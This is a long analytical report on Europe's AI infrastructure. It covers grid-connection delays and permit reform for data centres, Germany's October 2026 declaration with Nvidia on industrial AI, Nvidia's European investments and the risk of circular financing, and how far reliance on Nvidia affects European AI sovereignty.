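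Few sites are that big. According to ENTSO-E's report, Europe has more than 10,500 data centres, but only 395 have at least 5 megawatts for their computers and only 17 have 50 or more. A 5-megawatt site would have room for a single POD only if about a quarter of its power were unused.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the sites with a megawatt or more to spare. Operators treat such figures as commercially sensitive, and even the grid companies have limited information on when a customer will need its full supply. The spare capacity could still be significant, because Europe's data centres have about 12.7 gigawatts for computers. If 5 per cent of that were free for several years, it would provide 635 megawatts, almost a third of the 2 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts for AI data centres at the end of 2026.

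Much of the unused power in data centres is already committed. A company that rents out space may have leased the power to tenants who haven't yet filled their racks and would object if a row of containers took it. A data centre with spare power may also lack the converters and cooling that a POD needs, and adding them could take longer than installing the POD itself.

Some sites have spare power because customers have been slow to come. AI companies may want GPUs at sites where nobody wanted ordinary servers, but the operator has to find those customers before it spends tens of millions of dollars on a POD.

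The other possibility is former industrial land, where a closed steelworks or power station may have a substation and heavy cables that a new site would wait years for. The grid operator and national rules determine whether a buyer can also take over the right to use that grid capacity, and another customer may have claimed it since the plant shut. The Commission wants governments to prefer such land when they choose areas for data centres, according to Arthur Cox.

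Grid operators' maps are the closest thing to a public list. The Belgian operator Elia publishes a map of where large new customers could connect in 2027 and 2031, either with a full supply or with one that Elia may sometimes reduce. ENTSO-E and the local grid companies are due to build a similar portal for all of Europe. These maps show where the grid has spare capacity, but developers still have to find and prepare a site there.

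### What could governments change?

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, is the EU's main plan for building data centres faster. Every country where companies are adding capacity would have to choose at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the law taking effect. Authorities would have 12 months to decide on permits for a project in a zone. They would issue a baseline permit for the whole zone in advance, covering the approvals that most data centres need. Outside the zones, projects that the Commission designates as strategic would get a decision within 18 months.

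The baseline permit does not cover the grid connection. Governments would instead analyse how much electricity each zone will need and pass the results to the grid planners, who could start building earlier. This is a sensible way to shorten the wait for projects in the 2030s, but it does little for developers already in the queue.

Jones Day describes the Act as offering priority grid connections to projects that meet sustainability criteria. The Commission is more cautious in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, where it writes that member states should "facilitate clear and efficient procedures for grid connection" and flexible agreements. How much priority a project gets would depend on national governments and regulators.

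None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. Arthur Cox expects them to adopt it no earlier than 2027 or 2028. If the Act took effect at the start of 2028, the first zones would exist by the middle of that year and the first projects could have their permits by mid-2029. After a year or two of construction, they would open in 2030 or 2031. The rules would need further steps before they applied in Norway, which is outside the EU, according to Standal and Storesund in *Data centers*.

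Faster permits would make little difference in Frankfurt or Amsterdam while the grid remains the slowest part of the project. At a site with power, cutting the permit stage from 18 months to 12 would save about as much time as DSX POD, and an operator could combine the two savings. Bird & Bird's *Faster approval procedures for data centres?* describes a related December 2025 proposal that would speed up environmental assessments and also treats data centres as a strategic sector. The Commission's June text still describes the proposal as pending legislation.

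Changing the order of the queue could help sooner. Many grid operators serve applicants in the order they applied, so a speculative project can hold up one that is ready to build. The Commission's European Grids Package sets out how governments can give weight to readiness instead. ENTSO-E suggests deposits, proof that the developer has the land, and penalties for those who withdraw late. It cites recent reforms in Romania and the United Kingdom. These measures create no new capacity, but they move serious projects up the queue by removing the others.

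In Great Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem wants to let large customers build their own high-voltage links if the grid company is too slow. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote that Ofgem planned a formal consultation for autumn 2026. Under the proposal, a developer with enough money could avoid waiting for the grid company to build the link, but it would still need a transformer and enough spare capacity on the wider network.

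Flexible connections, such as Britain's non-firm agreements, would probably shorten delays the most in the near future. ENTSO-E describes a version in which only part of the supply is conditional. EU law already provides for such agreements, as Arthur Cox points out, so governments and regulators don't have to wait for the new Act. The IEA recommends them, and Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, argues that they could help data centres avoid a wait of up to ten years.

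According to an American analysis that ENTSO-E cites, one data centre could reach full operation three to five years earlier if it accepted a flexible connection and brought its own generation. That is six to eleven times as much time as DSX POD would save, though the result is for a single site in the United States, and most on-site generators still burn fossil fuels. The grid operator would reduce the site's supply for only 40 to 70 hours a year, and software such as DSX Flex could cover some of those hours.

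Such agreements would also make fast installation more valuable. If a flexible connection cut the wait at a site near London from seven years to three, DSX POD would save 13 per cent of the remaining time rather than 6 per cent.

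## What did European governments and companies commit to?

On 19 October 2026, two days before Huang's keynote, the German government signed an agreement with Nvidia at the Invest in Germany Summit in Berlin. The agreement concerns AI models for industry, so it would not directly shorten the wait for electricity. Companies also made promises that week. A few had already spent money, while others described goals for the next decade.

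### The German agreement

ntv's *Bund kooperiert mit Nvidia bei Entwicklung von KI-Robotik* (2026) calls the document an "Absichtserklärung", or declaration of intent, while Stanciuc calls it a memorandum of understanding. In practice the two are much the same. The signatories say what they want to do together, normally without taking on duties that a court could enforce. A declaration like this does not order any GPUs, and it does not oblige Nvidia to deliver a model by a certain date.

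Germany's research and economy ministries signed a declaration with NVIDIA, according to EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026). They want to develop models for physical AI. Telecompaper's *Germany cooperates with Nvidia to advance physical AI* quotes a wider aim, to "systematically bring industrial AI into widespread use".

It is less certain which companies will take part. On the morning of the summit, deutschland.de's *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026) reported that the government expected about a dozen. It named Siemens, Audi and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image-generating models. EconoTimes' *Germany Seeks to Bring Smaller Firms Into NVIDIA Physical AI Plan* (2026) reports that after the signing, the government was still planning to recruit researchers, manufacturers and smaller firms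 through Plattform Industrie 4.0, a network of policymakers, companies, researchers and trade groups.

The government named two families of Nvidia models as possible starting points: Nemotron, which works mainly with language, and Cosmos, which generates and predicts video of physical scenes. Nvidia publishes the weights of both, so a German team could download a model and continue training it on German data.

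Suppose a maker of packaging machines wants a robot to pick up soft bags. Its engineers film a few hundred attempts and use Cosmos to generate thousands of variations with different lighting, bag shapes and positions. They train the robot's control model on the real and generated scenes, try it on a real machine, and add the failures to the next round of training. The company contributes the footage and its knowledge of what a good grip looks like. The general model already captures roughly how objects move and fall.

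Starting from an existing model saves a lot of computing. Nvidia trained its first Cosmos models on 10,000 H100 GPUs over three months, according to its paper on them. Deutsche Telekom's industrial AI cloud in Munich has 10,000 newer GPUs that are about 2.5 times as fast, and it would need more than a month to repeat that training using all of them.

Hintze, in *Nvidia-Deal mit Bundesregierung*, expects the Nvidia agreement to build on Germany's SOOFI project, in which German research institutes and the AI company Merantix Momentum are developing open language models. SOOFI's first model, presented in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 27 trillion tokens. The project's original funding ran out that summer, so the agreement could help to keep it going, though this is partly Hintze's conjecture.

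### Public money and computing

The government did not announce a budget. According to EconoTimes, the German business newspaper Handelsblatt had reported on 15 October that an earlier proposal envisaged public investment in the hundreds of millions of euros. Under that proposal, the state would have paid for computing and model training on Deutsche Telekom's cloud. Hintze also mentions a sum in that range, but says the government gave no figures at the signing.

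If the report is right, the money would be substantial for this kind of work. SOOFI received €20 million from the federal government. At an assumed price of €3 per GPU per hour, renting all 10,000 GPUs in Munich for a year would cost about €263 million. The government would not need all of them for a whole year to train a model like SOOFI's. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

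6 × 30 billion × 27 trillion = 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations

The Munich cloud can perform about 25 quintillion 16-bit operations a second. A training run using 40 per cent of that capacity would finish in less than six days. It could take less time if the model uses only part of its parameters for each token. Development also involves many failed and experimental runs, but Germany already has the computing power to train a model of this size.

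Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of the investment firm General Catalyst said that compute is the big bottleneck. Her firm has invested in Mistral AI, and a company that wants to compete with OpenAI needs far more GPUs than Munich has. But a group that wants a modest model for welding robots is more likely to run short of good recordings of welding than of compute.

A separate public programme may be larger. Bayern Innovativ's *BMWi launches AI initiative for industry* describes a planned European programme with over €1 billion for industrial AI, including robotics and autonomous production. The German economy ministry asked for project ideas by 21 January 2026, nine months before it signed with Nvidia. A project by a single company has to be worth more than €50 million, and a joint one generally more than €20 million. Few small manufacturers could take part except as junior partners, although the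 government says it most wants to reach them.

### What Merz asked of German companies

Merz warmly supported the partnership. According to Stanciuc, he said Germany wanted to be among the world's leaders in using AI and building it into industry. He called the Mittelstand, Germany's small and medium-sized companies, the country's biggest advantage and asked them to "open your doors for AI to make use of your data".

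His government had been saying some of this for months. In August his economy minister, Katherina Reiche, conceded that Germany would probably not win the race in large language models, but thought it was very well placed in industrial AI, according to *Reiche sees industrial AI as offering competitive advantage* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO urges German manufacturers to adopt AI* (2026) reports that Mario Draghi also sees manufacturing data as an area where Europe could compete with America and China.

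A company owner could reasonably hesitate to share data. The settings of a good machine are often a trade secret, and a model trained on data from fifty companies may help their competitors. Merz is asking companies to share this data even though, as Hintze points out, the government has not settled who will own the models or what each party must contribute. One way to reduce the risk is for a company to train its own copy of a shared model on its own servers and keep both the data and the improved copy, but other companies would not benefit from its improvements.

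Merz also wants to meet Huang at least once a year to review Germany's progress in AI, EconoTimes reports, citing Nvidia's account of their conversation. Merz said he hoped Huang would be "extremely happy" with Germany as a place to invest. A yearly meeting could put useful pressure on both sides, since the declaration has no public timetable. But they would need something to measure, such as how many small companies use the models in production. Huang would also not be a neutral judge of German progress, because more of it would usually mean more sales for Nvidia.

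Huang told the same audience that "electrons will never replace atoms", meaning that software would not make machine builders unnecessary. He also said of this industrial revolution, "You don't have another chance". That is hard to reconcile with a technology that has changed every few months. Companies that waited until 2026 to adopt AI could buy much better models than those available in 2023, often for less money.

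### What companies promised

Car makers described the most distant goals. Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia are aiming for Level 4 driving in the next decade, according to ComputerBase's *Nvidia GTC Berlin 2026* (2026). A Level 4 car drives itself within set conditions, such as certain roads or weather, and does not need a person ready to take over. Volvo is continuing to work with Nvidia on "eyes off" driving, in which the driver may look away from the road, and then on "mind off" driving. Neither car maker announced these plans as orders for a stated number of Nvidia chips.

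Deutsche Telekom made the largest investment, but it did so before Huang's appeal. Hintze reports that it built the Munich cloud with Nvidia and the data-centre company Polarise for €1 billion. Deutsche Telekom (2025) announced the cloud's first customers and users in November 2025. The software company SAP would supply applications for public bodies, and the wider group included Siemens, Agile Robots, the robot-software company Wandelbots and the drone maker Quantum Systems.

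| Company | What it has announced | How firm it is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom | AI cloud in Munich, €1 billion | Built before the October appeal | Hintze |
| Siemens | AI applications at its Erlangen factory | Tests under way; savings are estimates | EconoTimes |
| Agile Robots | 1,000 to 2,000 small humanoids in 2027 | Production plan | KSL |
| Mercedes-Benz | Level 4 driving in the next decade | Development goal | ComputerBase |
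| Volvo | "Eyes off" and "mind off" driving | Development goal | ComputerBase |
| Audi | Part in the government's AI project | Government expectation before the signing | *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* |
| CoreWeave, Nscale, Google Cloud | Use of DSX designs in Europe | Plan | Gibson |

None of these is a new binding order. SWI Compute did order about $1 billion of Nvidia systems, but that order was separate from the promises about robots and cars. The data-centre operators come closest to answering Huang's appeal. However, a plan to use DSX designs does not commit them to buying containers and may cover only the power-management software, which eight cloud companies were still "exploring".

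The most concrete project is Siemens's test of AI at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Bavaria. Before the factory can produce a new circuit board, engineers have to program the machines, decide the order of the steps and check that the parts fit. Siemens estimates that digital simulations could cut this work by up to 85 per cent, and expects AI-assisted planning to lower costs by up to 20 per cent.

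Both figures are the company's own estimates of the maximum, and the first applies only to preparation. If preparation makes up a tenth of a board's total cost, cutting it by 85 per cent saves 8.5 per cent of the total. The saving matters more to a factory that makes many different boards in small numbers, because it has to prepare more often. German factories often work this way, so the test is sensible.

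When Siemens expanded its partnership with Nvidia, the two companies wanted to build the world's first fully AI-driven, adaptive factories, starting with Erlangen in 2026. The October tests of AI applications there are a start, but fall far short of that goal.

The largest sums that week came from Made for Germany, a business initiative of 147 companies and investors, and had little to do with Nvidia. The initiative estimated that up to €4.1 trillion of investment and financing was possible in Germany by 2035. EconoTimes notes that this figure is an estimate of potential and covers energy, infrastructure and defence as well as AI. The members' own plans come to more than €850 billion between 2025 and 2028. They had already invested more than €200 billion in 2025, which leaves about €650 billion for the next three years, or about €217 billion a year, close to the 2025 rate.

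### Nvidia's own money

Nvidia is also investing in Europe. The trend.at article *Nvidia-Chef Huang sieht großes Robotik-Potenzial in Europa* (2026) quotes Huang as saying that the company had invested nearly $10 billion in the past year and announced stakes in 14 start-ups in the past week. The page's summary describes the $10 billion as an investment in those 14 start-ups, which Huang did not say.

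It is also unclear how much of the money Nvidia has paid out. Huang described the money as "invested", while KSL reports that Nvidia had "committed" it. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 adds that universities and research institutes are among the recipients, so not all of the money is for buying shares.

Four of the start-ups are German. Agile Robots makes robots, Avelios Medical makes hospital software, Mirelo develops AI models for video and sound, and Reflex Aerospace builds satellites. Nvidia did not disclose the size of any of these investments. Its investments in Germany total almost $1 billion, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Bundesregierung und Nvidia wollen KI in der Industrie vorantreiben* (2026), which would be about a tenth of the European figure if both cover the same period. Huang had announced investments in four French start-ups the week before, during a visit to France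 in which he also met President Emmanuel Macron.

This is a lot of money for the start-ups, but $10 billion is only about ten days of sales for Nvidia's data-centre business, which took in $89 billion in a single quarter, EconoTimes reports. The investments also make some of the Berlin announcements less independent than they look. Agile Robots, for example, plans to make humanoids with Nvidia's technology, and Nvidia partly owns the company. It may still be a good plan, but it is weak evidence of what a robot maker would choose without Nvidia's money.

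### Does engineering skill give Europe an advantage in physical AI?

Huang argues that Europe's skill with precise machines, and the data that come with it, give it an advantage in physical AI. The Berlin promises are weak evidence for this, because they show that European companies want to work with Nvidia, but American and Chinese companies do too. Better evidence would be customers switching from Chinese robots to European ones because the European ones work better.

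Europe installs far fewer industrial robots than China. Factories worldwide installed about 542,000 in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body. Chinese factories installed 295,000 of them and European factories 85,000, including about 27,000 in Germany. American factories installed 34,000, so Europe is ahead of the United States in robot installations, though not in computing.

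These numbers are a better guide to where companies use robots than to who can make them. Europe's robot makers were long among the best in the world and sold many of their machines to China, but selling there is getting harder. Chinese suppliers had 57 per cent of the Chinese market in 2024, up from about 28 per cent a decade earlier.

Europe has also sold some of its best robot companies. The Chinese appliance maker Midea has controlled Germany's KUKA since 2017, and in October 2025 the Swiss-Swedish group ABB agreed to sell its robot division to Japan's SoftBank for about $5.4 billion. The engineers and factories can stay in Europe after such a sale, but the foreign owner decides where to develop the next generation of robots, and much of the profit leaves.

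China also leads in humanoid robots, which are newer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025. More than 5,000 came from AgiBot in Shanghai, while Tesla and Figure, two of the best-known American developers, shipped around 150 each. Agile Robots' plan for 2027 is ambitious by European or American standards, but even its upper figure is less than half of what AgiBot shipped in 2025. The market will probably have grown a good deal by 2027.

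Shipment figures can make a company look more successful than it is, since many early humanoid robots went to laboratories, shows and training centres, and few did a full day's work in a factory. A European company could start late and still make the first humanoid worth its price, but it would be competing with well-funded rivals. Figure alone raised more than $1 billion in September 2025, more than Nvidia says it has invested in all of Germany.

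Huang's point about data is only partly right, because Europe's data gives it a greater advantage in running factories than in humanoids. A German factory may have twenty years of records of vibration, temperature and motor current. These are very useful for predicting when a bearing will fail or finding out why a batch of parts came out badly, but much less useful for teaching a robot hand to plug in a cable, because they do not show how a hand should move. Developers usually get that information from video, simulation or people who steer the robot by remote control, and a company in Shenzhen can hire such operators as easily as one in Stuttgart.

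Companies' engineering skill can also help them with AI only once they use it. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The share was about 55 per cent among large companies and 17 per cent among small ones. Most of the AI they used was software for reading or writing text, so the share using AI to control machines must be much lower. Merz has good reason to address the Mittelstand, but its data are currently the least likely in industry to reach an AI model.

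The keynote showed some of the remaining difficulties on a small scale when Huang told some of the 25-centimetre robot ducks to take a nap. KSL reports that three fell over as ordered, the fourth did not at first, and another faced the wrong way while he finished his speech. *Nvidia's Berlin keynote highlights AI scaling challenges in Europe* (Liang, 2026) found that the demonstration exposed limits in motion control, understanding instructions and carrying them out reliably. A toy-sized robot on a noisy stage is weak evidence about machines in a factory. Still, good mechanical engineering would help mainly with motion control, while understanding instructions and carrying them out reliably depend more on AI models and computing.

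Nvidia may also be making mechanical skill less scarce. On the day of the keynote, it added a reference design for a humanoid robot to Isaac, its robot development platform, along with training data, simulation tools and software that runs on the robot. Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design at GTC*, says the aim is to bring more industrial robot makers into a single software system. As with DSX POD, other companies can build from Nvidia's plan. This helps small European firms that know gearboxes but have no AI team, but it equally helps firms elsewhere that have AI teams and little mechanical expertise.

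Europe has an advantage in some parts of physical AI, especially factory equipment and automation, where Siemens can test a model on its own production line and then sell the result to thousands of existing customers. In humanoid robots, Europe has good engineers and a few promising companies, but China already makes far more of them.

### Since October

The German agreement appears to have had few public results by early December 2026. The government's next step was to bring companies and researchers into the project through Plattform Industrie 4.0. A budget, a contract with Deutsche Telekom or a decision on who owns the models would each turn part of the declaration into a commitment.

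Some of the company plans are easier to check because they have near-term dates. Agile Robots was due to start production by the end of 2026, and Nvidia's partners plan to deliver the first PODs in early 2027. Mercedes-Benz has set a later target, in the 2030s.

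## Does relying on Nvidia make Europe's AI more independent or less?

The answer depends on what Europe would do otherwise. A German company that uses Nvidia GPUs in Munich has more control than one that rents the same GPUs from an American cloud company in Iowa. But both need Nvidia for their next chips, and no European company makes a GPU that could replace Nvidia's. Nvidia also owns stakes in many European companies that use its products.

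### Why Nvidia wants Europe to have its own AI

A few very large American companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, buy most AI chips. These three also design their own and could one day buy far fewer from Nvidia. A ministry or a hospital group can't design its own chips, which makes it an attractive customer for Nvidia.

In *I am giving you money!*, Basu (2026) describes Huang's plan as a new market of governments and institutions that want their own data centres running open models. This market could keep demand up if the "neoclouds", companies that borrow money to buy GPUs and rent them out, get into trouble. The shares and bonds of CoreWeave, one of the largest, had already plunged by October. In *Nvidia is love-bombing European startups*, Butcher (2026) adds that Nvidia has to find growth elsewhere because the United States keeps its best chips out of China.

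### What the $10 billion covers

Huang said in Paris on 13 October that Nvidia would announce $2 billion of European investments within a week, on top of $8 billion over the past year, according to Dina's *Nvidia plans $2B in European AI deals in the next week* (2026). Together they make up the $10 billion. 科创板日报's *英伟达GTC柏林大会即将开幕 黄仁勋将发表主题演讲* (2026) adds the same two figures and calls the total "investments and commitments".

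McHugh called this money "invested", while Pires (2026), in *Nvidia investe nove mil milhões na Europa e apoia quatro startups alemãs*, wrote that Nvidia was going to invest it. KSL called it "committed", as did Tsai (2026) in *Nvidia DSX POD challenges traditional AI data center construction*. "Committed" is the safest word, because Nvidia had promised the last $2 billion only days before the keynote and had probably not paid out much of it. Nothing suggests that Nvidia will invest a further $10 billion.

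The start-ups Huang named on the tour are mostly small:

- **France:** Doctolib (digital healthcare), Genesis AI (robotics), Pigment (business planning software) and Entalpic (new materials), as Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia plans $2 billion in new European AI investments* describes them.
- **Britain:** Riverlane (error correction for quantum computers), Foresight (software for managing data-centre construction), Hiverge (better algorithms), and Boltz and Prima Mente (AI for biology).

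With the four German companies, that makes 13 of the 14 stakes Huang counted. Nvidia did not disclose the size of any British investment. If the whole $2 billion went to 14 start-ups, each would get $143 million on average. But Riverlane, Foresight, Boltz and Hiverge had previously raised only about $190 million between them, going by the figures in Butcher (2026), *Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia*. So either a few companies got most of the money, or the $2 billion includes other things. These may include the $250 million of computing that Nvidia is donating to British universities over five years. Butcher points out that this is not cash, and it probably costs Nvidia less than its stated value.

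The larger investments came earlier. In September 2025 Huang announced £500 million for Nscale, which raised $1.5 billion in two rounds that autumn, according to the financial site Parameter. In October Nvidia agreed to buy $1 billion of shares in Nokia, the Finnish maker of telecoms equipment. It also joined funding rounds at Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs. The size of a round is a poor guide to how much Nvidia invested, since ASML alone provided €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion that Mistral raised in September 2025.

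### How an investment can come back as sales

Suppose Nvidia buys €100 million of new shares in a company that rents out GPUs. The company borrows another €300 million and builds a data centre:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia buys shares | €100 million |
| Banks and bond investors lend | €300 million |
| The company spends on the data centre | €400 million |
| Of this, it pays for Nvidia systems | €240 million |
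| Nvidia keeps after production costs, at 70 per cent | €168 million |

Nvidia has invested €100 million, sold €240 million of equipment and still owns the shares. The lenders provided most of the money for the equipment, and may have lent it only because Nvidia had invested.

If enough customers rent the GPUs, the company repays its loans and everyone gains. If they don't, the lenders may end up with used GPUs worth much less than the loan. Nvidia's shares in the company could become worthless and the company would stop ordering, but Nvidia would keep the €240 million. Rising sales may also have misled other investors into thinking demand was strong, when part of it existed because Nvidia paid for it.

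Nscale's business closely resembles this example, but Doctolib's does not, because an online healthcare company spends most of its money on staff. If a start-up spends a tenth of a €100 million investment on renting GPUs, and half of the rent eventually reaches Nvidia, Nvidia gets back only €5 million. Investing in start-ups makes more sense as a way to ensure that the ones that grow build their products on Nvidia's technology than as a way to create sales this year.

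Nvidia's European investments are worth about ten days of its data-centre sales, too little to explain its growth. The worldwide sums are more worrying. Dina reports that Nvidia's stakes in companies that buy its chips were worth $99 billion by July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. Rising share prices probably account for some of the increase, but Nvidia also committed more than $40 billion to AI companies in the first four months of the year, about a third of four months' data-centre sales at the recent rate.

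### The Bank of England's warning

On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank accepts that AI investment has supported global growth, but it worries that this financing ties companies, their lenders and their investors so closely that trouble in one place is more likely to spread.

Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones report, cites Bank of England figures showing that the largest cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, about 8 per cent of all bonds from financially solid companies. Their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. Some of these commitments do not appear on their balance sheets, because a separate company borrows the money and the cloud company guarantees the loan or promises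 to rent the building. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell who would have to pay if AI earned less than expected.

These figures concern the American cloud companies much more than Nvidia's European stakes. Europe would still feel the effects, because the same banks and bond investors would have to finance its data centres. A lender that has just lost money on a neocloud in Texas will probably charge a similar company in Norway a higher interest rate.

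### Is this ordinary business?

Nvidia's defenders have a reasonable case. Suppliers have long helped customers buy their products. Car makers, for example, run their own banks, and aircraft manufacturers sometimes lend to airlines. Brian Colello, an analyst at Morningstar, sees Nvidia as reinvesting spare cash across the AI industry, and Parameter notes that it also gives these companies technical help.

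Independent investors, who do not profit when a start-up buys a GPU, have backed many of the same companies. Riverlane's include the British government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund. Macquarie, an Australian bank, led Foresight's last big round through its venture arm, and Andreessen Horowitz co-led Boltz's. Doctolib's price had also fallen before Nvidia invested, so Nvidia does not seem to have been paying any price to keep a customer. Shares sold in April valued the company at €3.6 billion, 38 per cent below its 2022 valuation.

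During the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, though, Lucent and Nortel lent their customers large sums to buy network equipment, then lost billions when many of those customers failed. Nvidia mostly buys shares in its customers instead of lending to them, so they don't have to repay it, but its equipment sales could disappear as quickly as Lucent's and Nortel's did.

The best test is whether the final users pay with their own money. Mistral does fairly well on this test, because ASML, Capgemini and Amadeus have agreed to buy computing from it for several years. A GPU rental company whose main customers are AI start-ups funded by Nvidia would do much worse.

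### What the two sides mean by sovereign AI

Huang and his partners argue that a country gains control when the computers are on its soil and a local company runs them under local law. Nvidia made this case in Paris in 2025 and said data centres on a customer's own premises were especially valuable for governments, banks and hospitals. Hacker reported that David Reger, the founder of the German robot maker NEURA Robotics, said the industrial cloud in Munich would help Europe "stay in control of its future". Reger is not a neutral source, because Nvidia now owns part of NEURA, according to trend's *Nvidia investiert 10 Milliarden in Europa* (2026).

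In October 2026 Huang added open models to his argument, saying that they cost less to run and that countries can adapt them to their own languages and for their own sovereignty. Dina answers that open models reduce the cost of the model, but customers still have to pay Nvidia for the hardware. Alibaba, like Nvidia, sells what customers would need after choosing an open model. Its chairman had told an audience in Turin a week before Huang's remarks that open source was the only way for Europe to be truly independent.

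Basu concludes that countries seeking independence may end up relying more than ever on one American company. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, is the most senior European to raise the problem. According to *欧洲也想摆脱英伟达* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, she said at the Web Summit in Lisbon in November that Europe depends heavily on Nvidia and a few other American companies for AI chips, and that independence in chips has to come before independence in any other technology. Nvidia said in June 2026 that it supplies more than 90 per cent of Europe's AI factory projects. *Χωρίς Plan B απέναντι στην Nvidia η Ευρώπη* (2026), an article in the Greek publication To Pontiki, says Europe has no plan B.

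Virkkunen is too strict about the order of events. European companies that use American chips already write their own software and keep their data under European law. If they had to wait for a European GPU first, they would lose years. But she is right that Nvidia's local partners can't promise control over what Nvidia decides.

### Who controls each layer?

Huang's own list of layers makes the disagreement easier to resolve. The Munich cloud is a useful example because it is the strongest case for Nvidia's view:

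| Layer | Who has control | What Europe could keep doing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | European grid and power companies | Run the site, though some fuel is imported |
| Chips | Nvidia, its manufacturer TSMC in Taiwan, and the US government | Use the GPUs it already has |
| Data centre | Deutsche Telekom | Choose customers and protect their data |
| Models | European, American and Chinese developers | Use and change open models it has downloaded |
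| Applications | Mainly SAP, Siemens and other software companies | Develop and sell its own software |

Ownership makes the most difference at the data-centre layer. American courts can order American companies to hand over data they store abroad. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's legal director in France, told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach the American authorities this way. Deutsche Telekom is less exposed, although its majority stake in T-Mobile US gives it a lot to lose in a dispute with Washington.

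A model's openness matters more for independence than its nationality. Germany could keep using a downloaded copy of Nvidia's Nemotron even if Nvidia stopped publishing new versions, whereas a company that rents a closed model over the internet can lose access overnight. Mistral trained its Large 4 model on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in European data centres and planned to publish the weights in late October. Europe controls that model, but Mistral needed Nvidia's chips to make it.

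Chips are the weak layer in Europe's AI independence, even at public research centres. Blue Lion, a supercomputer for the Leibniz centre near Munich, uses Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to the company. American export rules cover such chips even when a Taiwanese factory makes them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited sales of advanced AI chips to most of the world. It exempted Germany, France and eight other EU countries, but not Poland, Austria, Portugal or Greece. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply, but the rule showed that Washington could treat members of the EU's single market differently.

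If the United States stopped all sales to Europe, the GPUs in Munich would keep working, so owning the data centre would protect Europe from a sudden shutdown. But computing elsewhere would keep growing about 2.5 times a year, and Europe's share would fall from 5 per cent to 2 per cent after one year and 0.8 per cent after two.

A complete stop in Nvidia's supplies to Europe is unlikely, because Europe is a large market and an ally. Europe also has some leverage, since TSMC can't make Nvidia's chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML, but withholding those machines would mean fewer GPUs for European buyers too. Higher prices are a more likely problem. If Nvidia's systems make up $30 billion of the $50 billion that Huang says a one-gigawatt site costs, a 20 per cent price rise would add $6 billion.

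Nvidia's policies can also change with its leadership. Caijing reports that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, three weeks after the keynote, during a scandal that included unproven allegations of Chinese espionage. O'Brien (2026), in *Why the Nvidia scandal is bad news for Europe’s AI ambitions*, writes that Huang had put money into open-source AI and fought Washington's attempts to restrict it. His departure has encouraged American politicians who want a harder line on China. Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *Huang controversy*, argues that the global contest over AI is making corporate interests harder to separate from national security. Huang's successor has a commercial reason to keep supporting open models, since they help sell GPUs, but European governments have no say in that decision.

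### How DSX POD could deepen the reliance

An operator that equips its own hall can buy GPUs from one company and network switches from another, and can replace part of the equipment later. A POD comes with Nvidia's racks, GPU connections and layout. An operator that adds MaxLPS and Flex would also use Nvidia's software to manage its power.

The 17 manufacturers compete on only part of the product. A buyer can choose between a container from Dell and one from Bull, which should keep down the price of assembly, but the GPUs inside come from Nvidia either way. Basu reports that in Berlin Nvidia also offered what it calls a "full-stack" option for sovereign AI, which combines its chips with a new family of its open models. A government that took this option would get its chips, data centre design and starting model from a single supplier.

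The dependence on Nvidia would matter most in about five years, when the first GPUs are due for replacement. The site's foundations, converters and pipes would still be usable. Another Nvidia POD would fit them, but a rival's container might need a different voltage or coolant temperature. Staying with Nvidia would then be cheapest, even if a competitor sold slightly better chips.

However, a container is easier to remove than racks, pipes and cables spread through a hall. If other chip makers designed containers for the same connections, an operator could replace an Nvidia POD with one of theirs in a few weeks. So the effect on Europe's independence depends on whether Nvidia publishes the connection specifications and competitors adopt them. European buyers could insist that Nvidia publish the specifications before any site is prepared.

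### What else could Europe buy?

AMD, another American company, is the closest substitute for Nvidia. It sells GPUs for the same work and has designed a 72-GPU rack to compete with Nvidia's. LUMI, a large public supercomputer in Finland, already uses AMD GPUs, so European researchers have experience with them. A second supplier gives buyers more bargaining power and helps when one company can't deliver, but AMD is subject to the same export rules as Nvidia and also depends on TSMC.

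Software makes changing suppliers harder. Programmers use Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, a set of tools that the company has developed for nearly twenty years. Common AI programs handle most of CUDA for the user, so a team with a standard model can often move to AMD with modest effort. But a company that has written its own CUDA code may need months to adapt and test it.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft offer their own AI chips, mainly through their clouds, and for some work these chips can be cheaper than Nvidia's. A European customer that used them would depend less on Nvidia but more on an American cloud company, which would control both the chip and the data centre. That would be worse for a hospital worried about its data.

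European companies are trying to build alternatives, but on a much smaller scale. SiPearl in France designs general-purpose processors, which work alongside GPUs rather than replacing them. Axelera AI in the Netherlands makes chips for running trained models. That market is easier to enter than the market for training chips because a small model may need only one chip to run. DARE, a research project with partners across Europe, began in 2025 with €240 million to develop processors based on an open standard. Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development in the year to January 2025, which is about DARE's whole budget every week.

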